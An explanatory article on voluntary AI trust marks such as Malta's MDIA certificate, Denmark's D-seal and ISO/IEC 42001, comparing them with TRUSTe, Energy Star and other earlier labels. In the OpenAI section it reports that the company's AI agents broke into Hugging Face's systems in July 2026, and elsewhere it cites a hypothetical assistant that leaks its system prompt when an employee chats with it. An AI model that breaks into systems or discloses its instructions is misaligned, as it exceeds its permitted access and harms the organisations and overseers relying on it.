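# Critiques of voluntary AI trust marks and the lessons of earlier labels

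## What does a voluntary AI trust mark attest, and who has sought one?

A voluntary AI trust mark is a seal or certificate that a company can choose to apply for, meant to show buyers or the public that its artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the company itself, meets set criteria. Other industries have used such marks for decades, including the Energy Star label on efficient appliances and the certificates that suppliers worldwide hold for ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. Governments and professional bodies began proposing marks for AI in the late 2010s, when companies were publishing ethical principles faster than outsiders could check whether they followed them.

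Supporters hope that marks will close that gap and let careful developers profit from their care. Critics answer that a firm can earn a mark with paperwork, and that the criteria are weak or come from the firms being judged. They also argue that a mark gives buyers little information about general-purpose models, which people use for tasks the developers never foresaw, and that hardly anyone applies. The last criticism is the easiest to check against numbers, but interpreting them requires knowing what each mark covers.

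### The parts of certification

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) surveys seven early programmes and proposals and names the parts they share. The *object* is the product, process, person or organisation being examined. The *applicant* controls the object and asks for the mark. The *assessor* checks the object against the criteria, the *certifier* awards the mark, and the *audience* is whoever relies on it. In the paper's example, a corporation develops an AI system, a consulting firm assesses it, and a government agency certifies it so that consumers can decide whether to buy it.

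One body may fill several of these roles. In self-certification, the applicant is also the certifier. Manufacturers of telecommunications equipment and motor vehicles, for example, routinely declare that their own products conform. This creates a conflict of interest, though audits and legal liability for false declarations can reduce it. In third-party certification, an outside body awards the mark. Cihon and colleagues rated self-certification of AI systems highest for feasibility and lowest for accuracy, but stressed that the ratings were their own judgements. Accreditation is a formal finding that a certifying body is competent and impartial, so it gives buyers no direct information about any AI product.

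Readers of a trust mark most need to know what it covers. A badge on a chatbot's web page may apply to the chatbot, to the chatbot in one use only, or to the company's internal procedures, and these are very different assurances.

### The case for marks

The argument for trust marks starts from the problem that buyers usually have neither the data nor the expertise to choose a good AI supplier or check whether it keeps its promises. Cihon and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hidden quality.

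A *credence attribute* is one that outsiders can identify only through repeated observation or at great cost. Bias is an example. A rejected job applicant cannot tell from a single decision whether a screening system disfavours women, but an organisation that collects thousands of decisions can. A *Potemkin attribute* is one that outsiders cannot identify without inside information. For example, they cannot tell from the finished product whether the developer tested it rigorously before release, so someone has to inspect the records.

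An assessor can do both jobs for many buyers at once. If buyers then favour developers that hold a mark, developers have a reason to behave well, since they get credit for meeting the criteria and risk being exposed if they fall short. This incentive depends on customers caring whether a developer holds the mark. Cihon and colleagues say voluntary programmes can succeed without regulation where such demand exists. They note that compulsory programmes show higher compliance, although some studies find voluntary ones more cost-effective.

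Some evidence from outside AI suggests that the mechanism works. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, in which certified firms were more likely to have the management practices in place, and firms with the practices performed better environmentally. These are correlations, and other studies in the same review found that richer firms adopt standards more substantively, so part of the effect may arise because well-run, well-funded companies seek certificates. For AI, Zeleti, Ojo and Zillner analysed existing labels and concluded that small and medium-sized firms could gain customer trust, easier market entry and lower legal risk from them.

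In 2021, methods for verifying fairness, explainability, safety and security were still under development, and documenting training data and models was the most mature technique. Anyone starting a scheme then had a strong incentive to check documents.

### Four schemes and their objects

Malta's government designed the most demanding of the early schemes. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) is a regulator that began by certifying blockchain software. Its *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019), a consultation draft, set out the procedure. MDIA would first examine the application, including whether the applicant and its main shareholders were fit and proper persons, and issue a letter of intent. The applicant would then hire a systems auditor from MDIA's public register and submit the auditor's report. If satisfied, MDIA would grant a two-year certificate.

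MDIA's certification applied to one AI system in one use. Cihon and colleagues describe two pieces of software that most applicants had to build in: a "harness" to safeguard how the system behaves in specified failure modes, and a "forensic node", physically located in Maltese jurisdiction, that logs the system's activity for later investigators. According to MaltaCEOs' *How MDIA's certification can give you peace of mind about your technology*, an applicant who could not feasibly build a node had to give technical reasons and find an alternative that MDIA would accept.

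The IEEE, an international association of engineers, also chose to certify AI systems. It first called its programme ECPAIS and later renamed it CertifAIEd. In the version that Cihon and colleagues reviewed, a developer would earn a quality mark by following a checklist of recommendations on transparency, accountability and bias. The IEEE had not yet decided whether an auditor would verify the answers. Cihon and colleagues wanted a separate mark for each of the three subjects, which seems right because a system can be transparent and still be biased.

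Denmark's D-seal is awarded to companies. Business federations and the Danish Consumer Council created it with money from the Danish Industry Foundation. In *Danmarks nye mærkningsordning for it-sikkerhed og ansvarlig dataanvendelse*, the programme's director, Jensen (2021), openly described it as a marketing tool for those companies. Its eight criteria range from management and staff training to technical security and data ethics. The seventh, on reliable algorithms and AI, covers human oversight, transparency, and the quality of data and models. A company first assesses itself online for free, then pays for an inspection, and receives the seal if it passes. The number of criteria depends on the company's size and use of data, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. For the lowest-risk group, Jensen lists the AI criterion as dependent on scope, so a firm in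 that group can display the D-seal without any examination of AI.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how its products perform. In a 2026 commentary, Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) writes that it requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. ISO and IEC do not issue certificates themselves. Private certification bodies, some of them now accredited, carry out the audits. Bologa notes that a certificate does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or prevent misuse of Claude, and this is a serious limit for frontier models.

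Some marks attest measured performance. The British standards company BSI tests models for bias and for robustness on unfamiliar data before awarding its AI Performance Mark of Trust, which the firm iVolution has obtained.

### Who has applied

Malta launched its AI programme in the summer of 2020. When Cihon and colleagues finished their paper in May 2021, nobody had applied.

MDIA's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) announced a new assessment framework to widen the authority's certification "beyond certification for DLT solutions" (DLT, or distributed ledger technology, includes blockchain). This wording is odd because MDIA had opened AI certification two years earlier, and it suggests that the AI programme had little effect. OECD's *AI Certification Programme* (2025), an entry in an international policy database, lists the scheme as inactive and complete. The entry also lists the scheme under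 university degree programmes, so it deserves only moderate weight.

The successor is the Technology Assessment Recognition Framework (TARF), which offers graded recognition to almost any software and lists AI as one of four domains. According to MDIA's *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework*, a self-assessment at Level 0 earns an acknowledgement. Level 1, a period in a supervised testing programme or "sandbox", earns a Mark of Credit, as does a technology review at Level 2. Only Level 3 leads to certification. MDIA has stated that TARF replaced its voluntary blockchain certification and has been less explicit about AI. But MDIA's overview of current awards, *Recognitions*, lists TARF and the sandbox and no separate AI certificate, so TARF appears to have replaced the AI certification in practice too.

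MDIA receives few applications. The section on recognitions in its *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025 lists nine applications from individual technical experts, six of them renewals, and ten active applications in the sandbox, which also admits technologies other than AI. It gives no number for certified AI systems, though MDIA would presumably have reported one if it had certified several.

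One award to an AI system is documented in some detail. MDIA's *Mark of Credit* (2026), a letter from April, recognises a Smart Utilities pilot project at Malta's environment and energy ministry. MDIA gave the Level 1 mark, valid for one year, for completing the sandbox process on data privacy and security, change management, organisational structures and alignment with Malta's ethical AI framework. MDIA says the mark is not a licence or a regulatory approval. The holder is a government ministry, so it has no market to win by displaying the mark. MDIA was already overseeing six government AI pilots in 2022, including one in energy utilities, and the Smart Utilities project may well have started as that pilot.

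The D-seal drew more interest at the outset. Information Age's *Denmark launches seal of approval for tech* reported that over 50 companies were undergoing certification when the seal launched in September 2021. That figure is now five years old and covers companies still being certified, so it doesn't show how many hold the seal today. The companies were not all AI developers. DataEthics.eu's *Danish Labeling Program for Digital Accountability* lists Vissevasse, a small web shop that sells posters and notebooks, among the first holders. A later holder, the examination platform UNIwise, is closer to the kind of business where an AI criterion would matter. The IEEE mark was still in development in 2021 and had no holders.

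However, CEPA lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. These companies make up a large part of the commercial AI industry, and adoption took less than three years. The certificates held by AWS, Google and Microsoft cover only parts of their AI operations. The list shows that the largest firms find the certificate worthwhile, but it is no evidence about the thousands of smaller ones.

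### Why one certificate spread

Cost does little to explain why more AI developers have not sought trust marks. For blockchain systems, MDIA's *Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2018) proposed €5,000 in processing fees and €40,000 for a two-year certificate, plus the auditor's fees. Similar charges for AI applicants would have given start-ups good reason to stay away, and MDIA was itself considering rebates for them. But the D-seal was cheap, and AI developers still did not apply in large numbers. Jensen gives inspection prices from 2,800 kroner (about €375) for a firm with fewer than ten employees to 52,250 kroner (about €7,000) for one with several hundred. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, is costly enough that CEPA's Bologa expects small vendors to struggle to pay the consultants and auditors.

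Demand from corporate buyers explains more. According to Bologa, nervous business customers want evidence that an outside auditor has examined how a supplier manages AI, and a cloud provider with thousands of such customers can answer them all with one certificate. Malta was counting on demand from government purchasers, businesses and consumers, but it did not come in the first year. The Danish planners had a warning of the same problem in a report on the prototype by the business ministry (Erhvervsministeriet), *Afrapportering fra sprintforløb til udvikling af prototype for ny datamærkningsordning*. It found that most companies welcomed the idea, but firms with simple data, such as car mechanics and hairdressers, struggled to see what a mark would do for them. Consumers said in a study that they would pay extra to buy from digitally responsible companies, but they may not do so in practice.

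Recognition abroad probably matters too. An ISO certificate means the same thing to a buyer in Singapore as to one in Chicago. A Maltese certificate required a log to be stored in Malta, which was awkward for a company selling worldwide.

ISO/IEC 42001 may have spread partly because it requires less scrutiny of the AI itself, perhaps the least noticed reason for its uptake. A company can certify its management system once and go on changing its models. Malta's certificate attached to a particular system, and the 2018 proposals included a €1,000 fee for each material change to the software and fines of up to €10,000 for failing to seek prior approval where a change required it. Those terms are a heavy burden for a developer that updates its models every few weeks. Cihon and colleagues warn that onerous assessments can deter even applicants who would pass.

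### The voluntary option in the European Union

The European Commission considered a voluntary label for AI and chose not to rely on one. Its 2020 White Paper proposed compulsory third-party assessment for high-risk applications and a voluntary scheme for the rest. Cihon and colleagues found the wording ambiguous but tentatively read the voluntary scheme as self-certification with penalties for false claims. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission compared a voluntary labelling scheme with several forms of binding law. It preferred binding requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for others, and legislators kept that division in the 2024 Act. A voluntary label would have covered only firms that applied for it, and the firms that most needed scrutiny had the least reason to do so.

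The EU has postponed some of the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, and CEPA's Bologa argues that private certificates are filling the gap in the meantime. In July 2026 the European standards bodies published a first standard to help companies comply with the Act. It covers how providers of high-risk systems organise and document quality control. Once the Commission formally recognises it, companies that follow it will gain a legal presumption of compliance, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not provide. Bologa expects companies to adopt both standards, the European one for regulators and ISO/IEC 42001 for customers.

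## How can a mark be awarded without making AI safer or fairer?

Someone who sees a trust mark on an AI product usually assumes that the holder meets the criteria and that meeting them does some good. Either assumption can be wrong on its own. Cihon and colleagues use terms from management research for the two failures. *Symbol-substance decoupling* means that a mark describes its holder inaccurately, typically because the holder does not meet the criteria. *Means-ends decoupling* means that the holder meets all the criteria but the mark still does not achieve its purpose.

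Stricter inspection will catch a developer that lied about testing its model for bias, but it won't help if the required bias test measures the wrong thing.

### Ethics washing with a certificate

Ethics washing means professing ethical standards to gain a reputation without acting on them. The charge arose over AI companies' published ethical principles, and Cihon and colleagues treat ethics washing as AI's form of symbol-substance decoupling. A mark could make the problem worse because it looks like an outside endorsement, whereas readers know that a list of principles is the company's own word.

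For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people in Switzerland about an existing seal for digital services. Several wanted assurance that companies would keep to the criteria and not just make "empty promises", and one called the criteria "Beautiful words, but all blah blah blah."

Security professionals make a similar complaint. In *Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable*, Singh (2026) imagines a corporate AI assistant that passes the buyer's security review because its vendor supplies all the necessary compliance certificates. Weeks later, an employee gets it to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that shape its behaviour, just by chatting with it. The case is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The certificates might also be accurate about whatever the auditors examined.

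Decoupling doesn't require a dishonest company. Cihon and colleagues cite research in which the same applicant adopted some parts of a scheme in earnest and others for show, sometimes because its staff disagreed about whether the criteria mattered. An AI company's safety staff might run every required test carefully while its product managers ignore the results.

They answer the charge of ethics-washing by arguing that an accurate scheme would reduce it, because companies could no longer get credit for principles they ignored. To keep the scheme accurate, they say, assessors should return regularly instead of checking once, and should collect their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. This argument is sound, but it depends entirely on how good the checks are.

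### What lax checks do to a mark

Suppose 1,000 developers apply for a mark and half of them are sound, meaning that they actually meet the criteria. If the assessor passes 90% of the sound developers and 10% of the unsound ones, 450 sound and 50 unsound developers get the mark. A buyer who sees the mark can then raise the estimated chance that a developer is sound from 50% to 90%, because 450 of the 500 holders are sound.

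Now suppose the assessor passes 80% of the unsound developers. There are 850 holders, of whom the same 450 are sound, and the chance is only about 53%. The buyer has learned almost nothing. The general rule is:

odds that a holder is sound = odds that an applicant is sound × (pass rate of sound applicants ÷ pass rate of unsound applicants)

The ratio in brackets is 9 with strict checks and 1.125 with lax ones. Passing more of the sound developers hardly helps. Even if all 500 passed the lax assessment, the chance would rise only to about 56%.

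A buyer sees the same badge in both cases, and would need to know how many unsound applicants the assessor turned away to tell them apart. Sound developers have less reason to pay for a mark that barely distinguishes them from unsound ones. If half of the sound developers stopped applying under the lax scheme, 225 sound and 400 unsound developers would hold the mark. Only 36% of holders would then be sound, and a buyer would do better to pick a developer at random. Critics have made this kind of charge against the privacy seal TRUSTe.

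### Criteria that miss their purpose

Even perfect inspection would not fix weak criteria. Cihon and colleagues attribute weak criteria to scheme designers who misunderstand the causes of the problem they want to solve, and describe three kinds of mistake.

Uniform rules ignore differences between places and changes over time. A scheme might require developers to use a particular dataset because it represents demographic groups well. When someone publishes a better dataset, developers of certified systems will still have to use the worse one.

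Narrow rules can shift harm elsewhere, which Cihon and colleagues call the waterbed effect. In their example, a standard improves the performance of certified AI systems but harms the environment, because the systems can meet it only by using more computing power and therefore more energy.

Rigid rules can block better solutions. A mark for hiring software might require developers to delete every applicant's sex and ethnicity to prevent discrimination. A developer that kept those fields to measure whether its system rejected women more often would then lose the mark. Malta's scheme allowed some flexibility, since applicants could propose an alternative to the required logging device.

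To make certification less rigid, Cihon and colleagues suggest relying less on fixed rules and more on changing a company's culture, so that its staff do the right thing in cases nobody foresaw. This can make a mark less accurate, because an assessor can more easily check whether a developer deleted a column of data than whether its engineers care about fairness. Cihon and colleagues concede that moral character is hard to test. They also note that the wide scope of Denmark's D-seal could encourage companies to think about their systems as a whole, but could make compliance harder to achieve and to explain to outsiders.

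People also disagree about which problems a mark should address. AI experts have long argued over whether to focus on present harms, such as biased decisions, or on the dangers of much more advanced systems. A mark that addresses one group's concerns well may seem irrelevant to the other.

### Do labels persuade people?

An undeserved AI label can do much damage only if people pay attention to labels. The best evidence that they do comes from the survey that Scharowski and colleagues ran after their interviews. The 302 respondents matched the Swiss population in age and sex. Each picked one low-stakes use of AI (recommending music, planning a route or comparing prices) and one high-stakes use (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval), then rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. The researchers then showed them the Digital Trust Label,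 a real Swiss seal with 35 criteria, and asked them to rate the same uses again, supposing the AI had earned it.

| Average rating (0–100) | Before the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

These effects are small to medium, and they may be inflated because the study had no control group that rated the systems twice without seeing a label. Respondents could also easily guess what the researchers were interested in, and the AI systems were imaginary.

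*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025), however, reports that an earlier study by Wischnewski and others found no evidence that trust seals for AI increased trust. Wischnewski's team suggested that labels work best on systems people already find moderately trustworthy, and less well on those they trust a great deal or hardly at all. This could reconcile the two results, since the Swiss effect was largest where trust began near the middle of the scale, but it is an explanation after the fact. Research on online shopping has been just as unsettled. One group first found that labels did not raise trust, then years later reported that they were highly effective.

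Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom had experience of building AI systems, and showed them prototype labels modelled on the EU's energy labels. The prototypes graded image-recognition models on qualities such as accuracy and energy use. The interviewees liked the labels' simplicity. Their trust depended mainly on how usable the label was and whether they found the body behind it credible, and they disagreed about whether developers should be allowed to certify themselves. One compared the label to those on washing machines and called it very "consumer-friendly, if what it says is true".

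Respondents in the Swiss study seem to have assumed that the Digital Trust Label covered more than it does. The label covers security, data protection, reliability of service and fair treatment of users. Its summary of criteria includes nothing on how often an AI system is right, and some interviewees warned that without such figures a label could lead to "blind trust". Yet median trust rose in all six uses, including medical diagnosis, where accuracy is surely what patients care about most. Only 2 of the 12 interviewees had understood "fair user interaction" as the label's designers meant it.

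An undeserved label does harm because people who rely on it drop doubts they would otherwise have kept. A patient who trusts a diagnostic system more is less likely to ask for a second opinion, and an employer may stop checking the candidates that its software rejects.

### General-purpose and frontier models

A general-purpose model has no single use to examine. The same model may draft contracts in one office and write software in another, and an assessor cannot test everything customers will ask it to do. This problem is hardest to overcome for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

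Even a thorough test gives only a partial picture of what a model can do. People keep finding better ways to prompt models and better tools to connect them to, which bring out abilities that earlier testers missed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company manages severe risks, therefore treats the result of a one-time test as the least a model can do. A certificate based on such a test could become out of date even if the model hasn't changed.

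The Digital Trust Label lasts three years, with two audits in that time, but an AI company may replace its main model several times over the same period. A management-system certificate remains valid through such changes, so it gives a buyer little information about the model in use today.

Test methods for the most serious risks are also immature. In its framework, OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation, such as using a model to sway public opinion, as exploratory. It also describes as exploratory most of its risk levels for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, OpenAI called for common measurements and coordinated evaluation. Certifiers can hardly hold developers to measurements that the industry has not yet agreed on.

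Buyers also struggle to find out what a certificate covers. IBM says its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to the management system for its Granite language models, but a customer of another IBM product would have to look closely to notice this limit. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) identifies a less visible gap. Each company declares which of the standard's 38 annex controls apply to it and justifies leaving out the rest. The certificate does not list the exclusions, so two companies can hold the same certificate after quite different audits.

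Tesseract Academy adds that certifiers had been selling these certificates for about 19 months when ISO and IEC published the standard for certifiers' competence in July 2025. Tesseract Academy sells audits of such claims, so it has an interest in doubting them, but it says the early certificates are not worthless.

### The case of OpenAI

OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with an unusually wide scope. According to its *Security & privacy* page, the management system covers its "consumer and business AI products and models", in its roles as both producer and provider of AI. By contrast, its information security certificate covers its developer interface, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, according to its *Trust Portal*, so it leaves out the consumer version of ChatGPT.

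The date of the AI certificate is harder to establish because OpenAI's page gives none. The earliest dated record is the *OpenAI* entry on StackPosture, a small tracking site, which records the certificate as listed on the company's portal on 10 June 2026. OpenAI therefore probably held it by early summer. Its scope at that time is less certain because the entry does not describe it. Customers also cannot check the scope product by product. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table dated 28 July, shows which of eight business products fall under three other audit programmes but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

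In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of OpenAI, calls the incident the "Hugging Face rogue AI controversy".

The certificate did not guarantee that a break-in would not happen, because a company can run its processes for managing AI risks properly and still have a serious incident. The break-in therefore does not prove ethics washing. To support that charge, critics would need evidence that OpenAI lacked the processes its auditor had confirmed. OpenAI's description of the scope also does not make clear whether the certificate covers models that the company is still testing.

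Means-ends decoupling is the more plausible worry, though whether it applies depends on what people think the certificate is for. The incident proves little either way if the aim is orderly management, but if the aim is AI that stays within its instructions, the certificate clearly didn't achieve it. Buyers could understandably expect the certificate to mean that AI will stay within its instructions. In a commentary for CEPA, Bologa calls ISO/IEC 42001 AI's first global trust mark and ends by writing that "the market is already deciding what counts as safe", but auditors attest to much less than safety.

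OpenAI has since announced a different kind of scrutiny in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026. Four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend. These subjects are much closer to the concerns raised by the break-in, and the assessments do not award a trust mark.

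### Criteria that last

Cihon and colleagues foresaw that technical criteria would age quickly, so they suggested putting more weight on people and institutions, for instance by requiring ethics training for AI developers. Companies, executives and citizens will still be involved in AI when today's techniques are obsolete, and principles such as fairness do not depend on any technique. Where criteria must be technical, they suggested that an expert body revise them periodically, and that a scheme should lapse if nobody does.

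This is a good defence of management-system standards against the complaint that AI changes too fast for certification. A company with clear lines of responsibility is better able to handle a danger that no standard mentions. But governance criteria stay relevant because they concern the company and not the model, so they cannot show whether a given model is safe to release. A buyer needs evidence about both the company and the model, and so far certifiers can supply the first much more readily.

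Cihon and colleagues also doubt that anyone could usefully certify the most advanced AI. If a system matched or exceeded human intelligence in many fields, people might be unable to correct a fault that an assessor found. They were writing in 2021 about the long term, and OpenAI's framework now includes loss of control among the risks the company must manage. They think certification may be useful only while such a system is being developed and humans still control it. Assessors would then certify the research programme, and rival developers could use certification to reassure one another about their safety measures. If governments were building the system, Cihon and colleagues suggest an international regime, perhaps like those that monitor nuclear, chemical and biological materials.

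## What happened with privacy seals, eco-labels and cybersecurity certificates?

Voluntary marks have existed in other industries long enough for researchers and investigators to compare them with what their holders did. Some marks went disproportionately to bad firms, while others were associated with real improvement. Much depended on how thoroughly the certifier checked and whether outsiders could measure what the mark promised.

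### TRUSTe and BBBOnline

TRUSTe began in 1997 as a privacy seal for websites. A company wrote a privacy policy, answered a questionnaire about its own practices and paid a fee. If TRUSTe approved, the company could display the seal where customers typed in their details. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation.

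Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether the seal picked out good sites. The study used SiteAdvisor's ratings of more than 500,000 popular sites from an internet provider's list. SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically, used software that entered a fresh email address in each web form and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

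| Group of sites | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnline privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About 95% of sites with TRUSTe's seal passed SiteAdvisor's tests, but sites without the seal passed more often. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org. It also held among sites with forms or downloads, which matters because complex sites have more ways to fail the tests.

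Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which a mark appeals more to less trustworthy applicants than to trustworthy ones. A well-known retailer gains little from a seal because shoppers already trust it, but a site that sells email addresses to spammers can gain a lot. Strict checks would reject the second site, while lax checks let it buy the same seal as the retailer. In Edelman's data, 0.38% of untrustworthy sites held the TRUSTe seal, against 0.17% of trustworthy ones, so sites with the seal were more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without it.

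TRUSTe's checks look lax. It earned a fee from a site only if it certified that site. Edelman cites a company fact sheet showing that it revoked two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints starting in January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

Edelman suggests that companies keep paying for worthless seals because some visitors are slow to learn to ignore them, so less trustworthy companies that join later profit from the reputation of the first holders. Membership lists fit this account. Untrustworthy sites made up 1.8% of holders in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006, though Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later conduct. Many visitors hardly knew the seals. *Do Consumers Understand the Role of Privacy Seals in E-Commerce?* describes a test in which 21 of 143 students said they recognised a "Web Shield" that the researcher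 had made from clip art, while only 11 recognised a genuine seal run by American accountants.

TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early version of the study that its processes were rigorous. It said that 12% of applicants failed on average, and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. It objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, a conflict of interest disclosed in the study.

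The objection about privacy is partly valid. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still meet TRUSTe's rules, so part of the gap reflects weak criteria rather than holders who broke them. Edelman replies that visitors take the seal as a sign of general good conduct. Swiss respondents later seem to have made a similar assumption, believing that the Digital Trust Label covered more than it did. The 12% figure is limited evidence because it doesn't show whether the rejected applicants were the bad ones. TRUSTe had also certified some very bad sites. Edelman notes in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah, a "free gifts" site, held the seal for over 13 months. A single test address given to the site received 485 emails a week.

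In 2014, the FTC charged that TRUSTe had skipped promised recertifications in over 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013 (Listokin, 2015, *Industry Self-Regulation of Consumer Data Privacy and Security*). The lapses began in 2006, the same year that the company defended its rigour. TRUSTe settled the charges.

TRUSTe's claim that all applicants had to make changes suggests that a seal could improve its holders even if it attracts poor ones. Listokin tested this by matching certified sites with similar uncertified ones and comparing how each group changed between 2007 and 2015. Sites that gained the seal in that period became almost 5% less likely to earn a good trust score, relative to the comparison group. Certified sites also became more likely to have suffered a data breach. But the trust-score result disappeared among sites that held the seal throughout, and the available measures of privacy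 barely correlated with one another. The study found no evidence that TRUSTe improved its members, and only weak evidence that it made them worse.

BBBOnline, run by the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local bureau with a satisfactory record on complaints. Its better score rests on having three bad sites instead of the roughly seven expected at the general rate, a difference that is not statistically significant. Among complex sites, the estimate in Edelman's table is negative, which contradicts the text. BBBOnline had issued only 631 privacy certificates when it closed the programme to new applicants, and it still had a backlog. Galexia's *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (2008) found TRUSTe's seal on only 7 of the world's 50 most visited sites, and no other seal on any of them.

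The most useful warning for AI is that dubious firms can join a scheme after reputable ones have given it credibility. Reputable companies founded TRUSTe partly to head off regulation, and the dubious sites came later. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the early holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so a careless vendor with a lenient auditor could now gain some credibility from holding the same certificate. Corporate buyers of AI have more protection than web shoppers did, since they can demand to see what an auditor examined. But researchers now have a harder task, because a throwaway email address was enough to expose a spammer, and nobody can test half a million AI systems for unfair decisions as easily.

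### Energy Star

The US government's Energy Star label had a similar weakness in 2010, although efficiency is far easier to measure than trustworthiness. Manufacturers certified most products themselves. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, invented four companies, submitted 20 fictitious products and obtained the label for 15 of them. These included a petrol-powered alarm clock and an electric heater with a feather duster attached, which the GAO had presented as an air cleaner.

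The agencies running the programme replied that 98% of the real products tested in an inspector general's review had met the requirements. Both findings can be true. Most manufacturers were honest, perhaps because competitors could buy their refrigerators and test them, but the programme was unlikely to detect a manufacturer that lied.

Within weeks, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped approving products automatically and began to demand laboratory reports. From 2011 it required products to be tested by accredited laboratories and certified by independent bodies. Certifiers also had to retest a sample of products each year. A public mark can therefore recover from an embarrassing failure, provided that someone looks for the failure and the mark's owner can change the rules.

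AI certifiers could easily copy the GAO's method by submitting a fictitious company, or a model with a known fault, to see which assessors approve it. The laboratory test would be harder to copy, because people dispute what fairness requires, whereas engineers agree on what a kilowatt-hour is. A hiring system that selects equal shares of men and women may have different error rates for each group, and a certifier would have to decide which measure counts. Energy Star's remedy therefore suits an AI mark for electricity use or resistance to a defined attack much better than a general mark for "responsible AI".

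### ISO 14001

The best evidence for supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 comes from the environmental standard ISO 14001, because both are management-system standards that outside auditors check. In 2005 the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared American industrial plants with and without ISO 14001 certification. Certified plants cut their toxic emissions more and complied better with clean-air law, even after statistical corrections for differences between plants that chose to apply and those that did not.

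Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own programme, improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The programme then had no outside audits and no real penalties. Potoski and Prakash attribute some of ISO 14001's success to its audits. That is consistent with the difference between the two programmes, but it doesn't prove that audits caused the difference.

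Certificates also hide large differences between holders. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann reported in 2011 that certified plants that used the standard daily performed better than those that applied it only superficially.

ISO/IEC 42001 will therefore probably improve some companies' conduct, at least where managers take it seriously, but showing that it has done so will be much harder. American law requires large plants to report their toxic emissions to a public register every year, and researchers used that register to compare certified plants with the rest. AI companies file no equivalent record of the harm their systems do.

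### The EU's rules on sustainability labels

The European Commission surveyed the European market and found some 230 sustainability labels, about half of which had weak verification or none. Directive 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026, bans companies from displaying a sustainability label unless it is based on a certification scheme or a public authority established it.

The directive requires such a scheme to be open on fair terms to every company that can meet its requirements. The scheme's owner must consult experts and affected groups when drawing up those requirements, and the scheme must have a procedure for suspending or withdrawing the label. A third party, independent of both the scheme's owner and the company, must monitor compliance, so a company can no longer put a green label of its own design on its packaging without outside checks.

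These conditions address labels that nobody checks. They do less about criteria that miss their purpose, because a scheme's operators can consult widely and still set lax requirements. The Energy Star case should also weaken the assumption behind the exemption for public authorities.

The directive defines a sustainability label as a voluntary mark that promotes a product, process or business for its environmental or social characteristics. Most AI marks probably fall outside this definition because they concern security, reliability or good management, but it would cover a seal for low-energy AI. It might also cover a seal for equal treatment in hiring, because the directive's preamble counts equal treatment and respect for human rights among social characteristics. That reading is untested, but a certifier planning a fairness mark for the European market would be wise to meet the directive's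 conditions anyway.

### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards. The vendor chooses a licensed laboratory and pays it to examine the product against a stated set of security claims. A national body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, long argued that this arrangement encourages vendors to look for the most lenient laboratory.

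In 2008 Anderson, Saar Drimer and Steven Murdoch showed that an evaluated card terminal could still be insecure. They tapped the card details and PINs passing through two models common in British shops, in one case with little more than a paper clip. The banking industry's trade body had described the terminals as evaluated under Common Criteria, but the British government's certifying body said it had never certified them. "Evaluated" meant only that a laboratory had done some work, though it sounded official, and the public could not read the laboratory's report.

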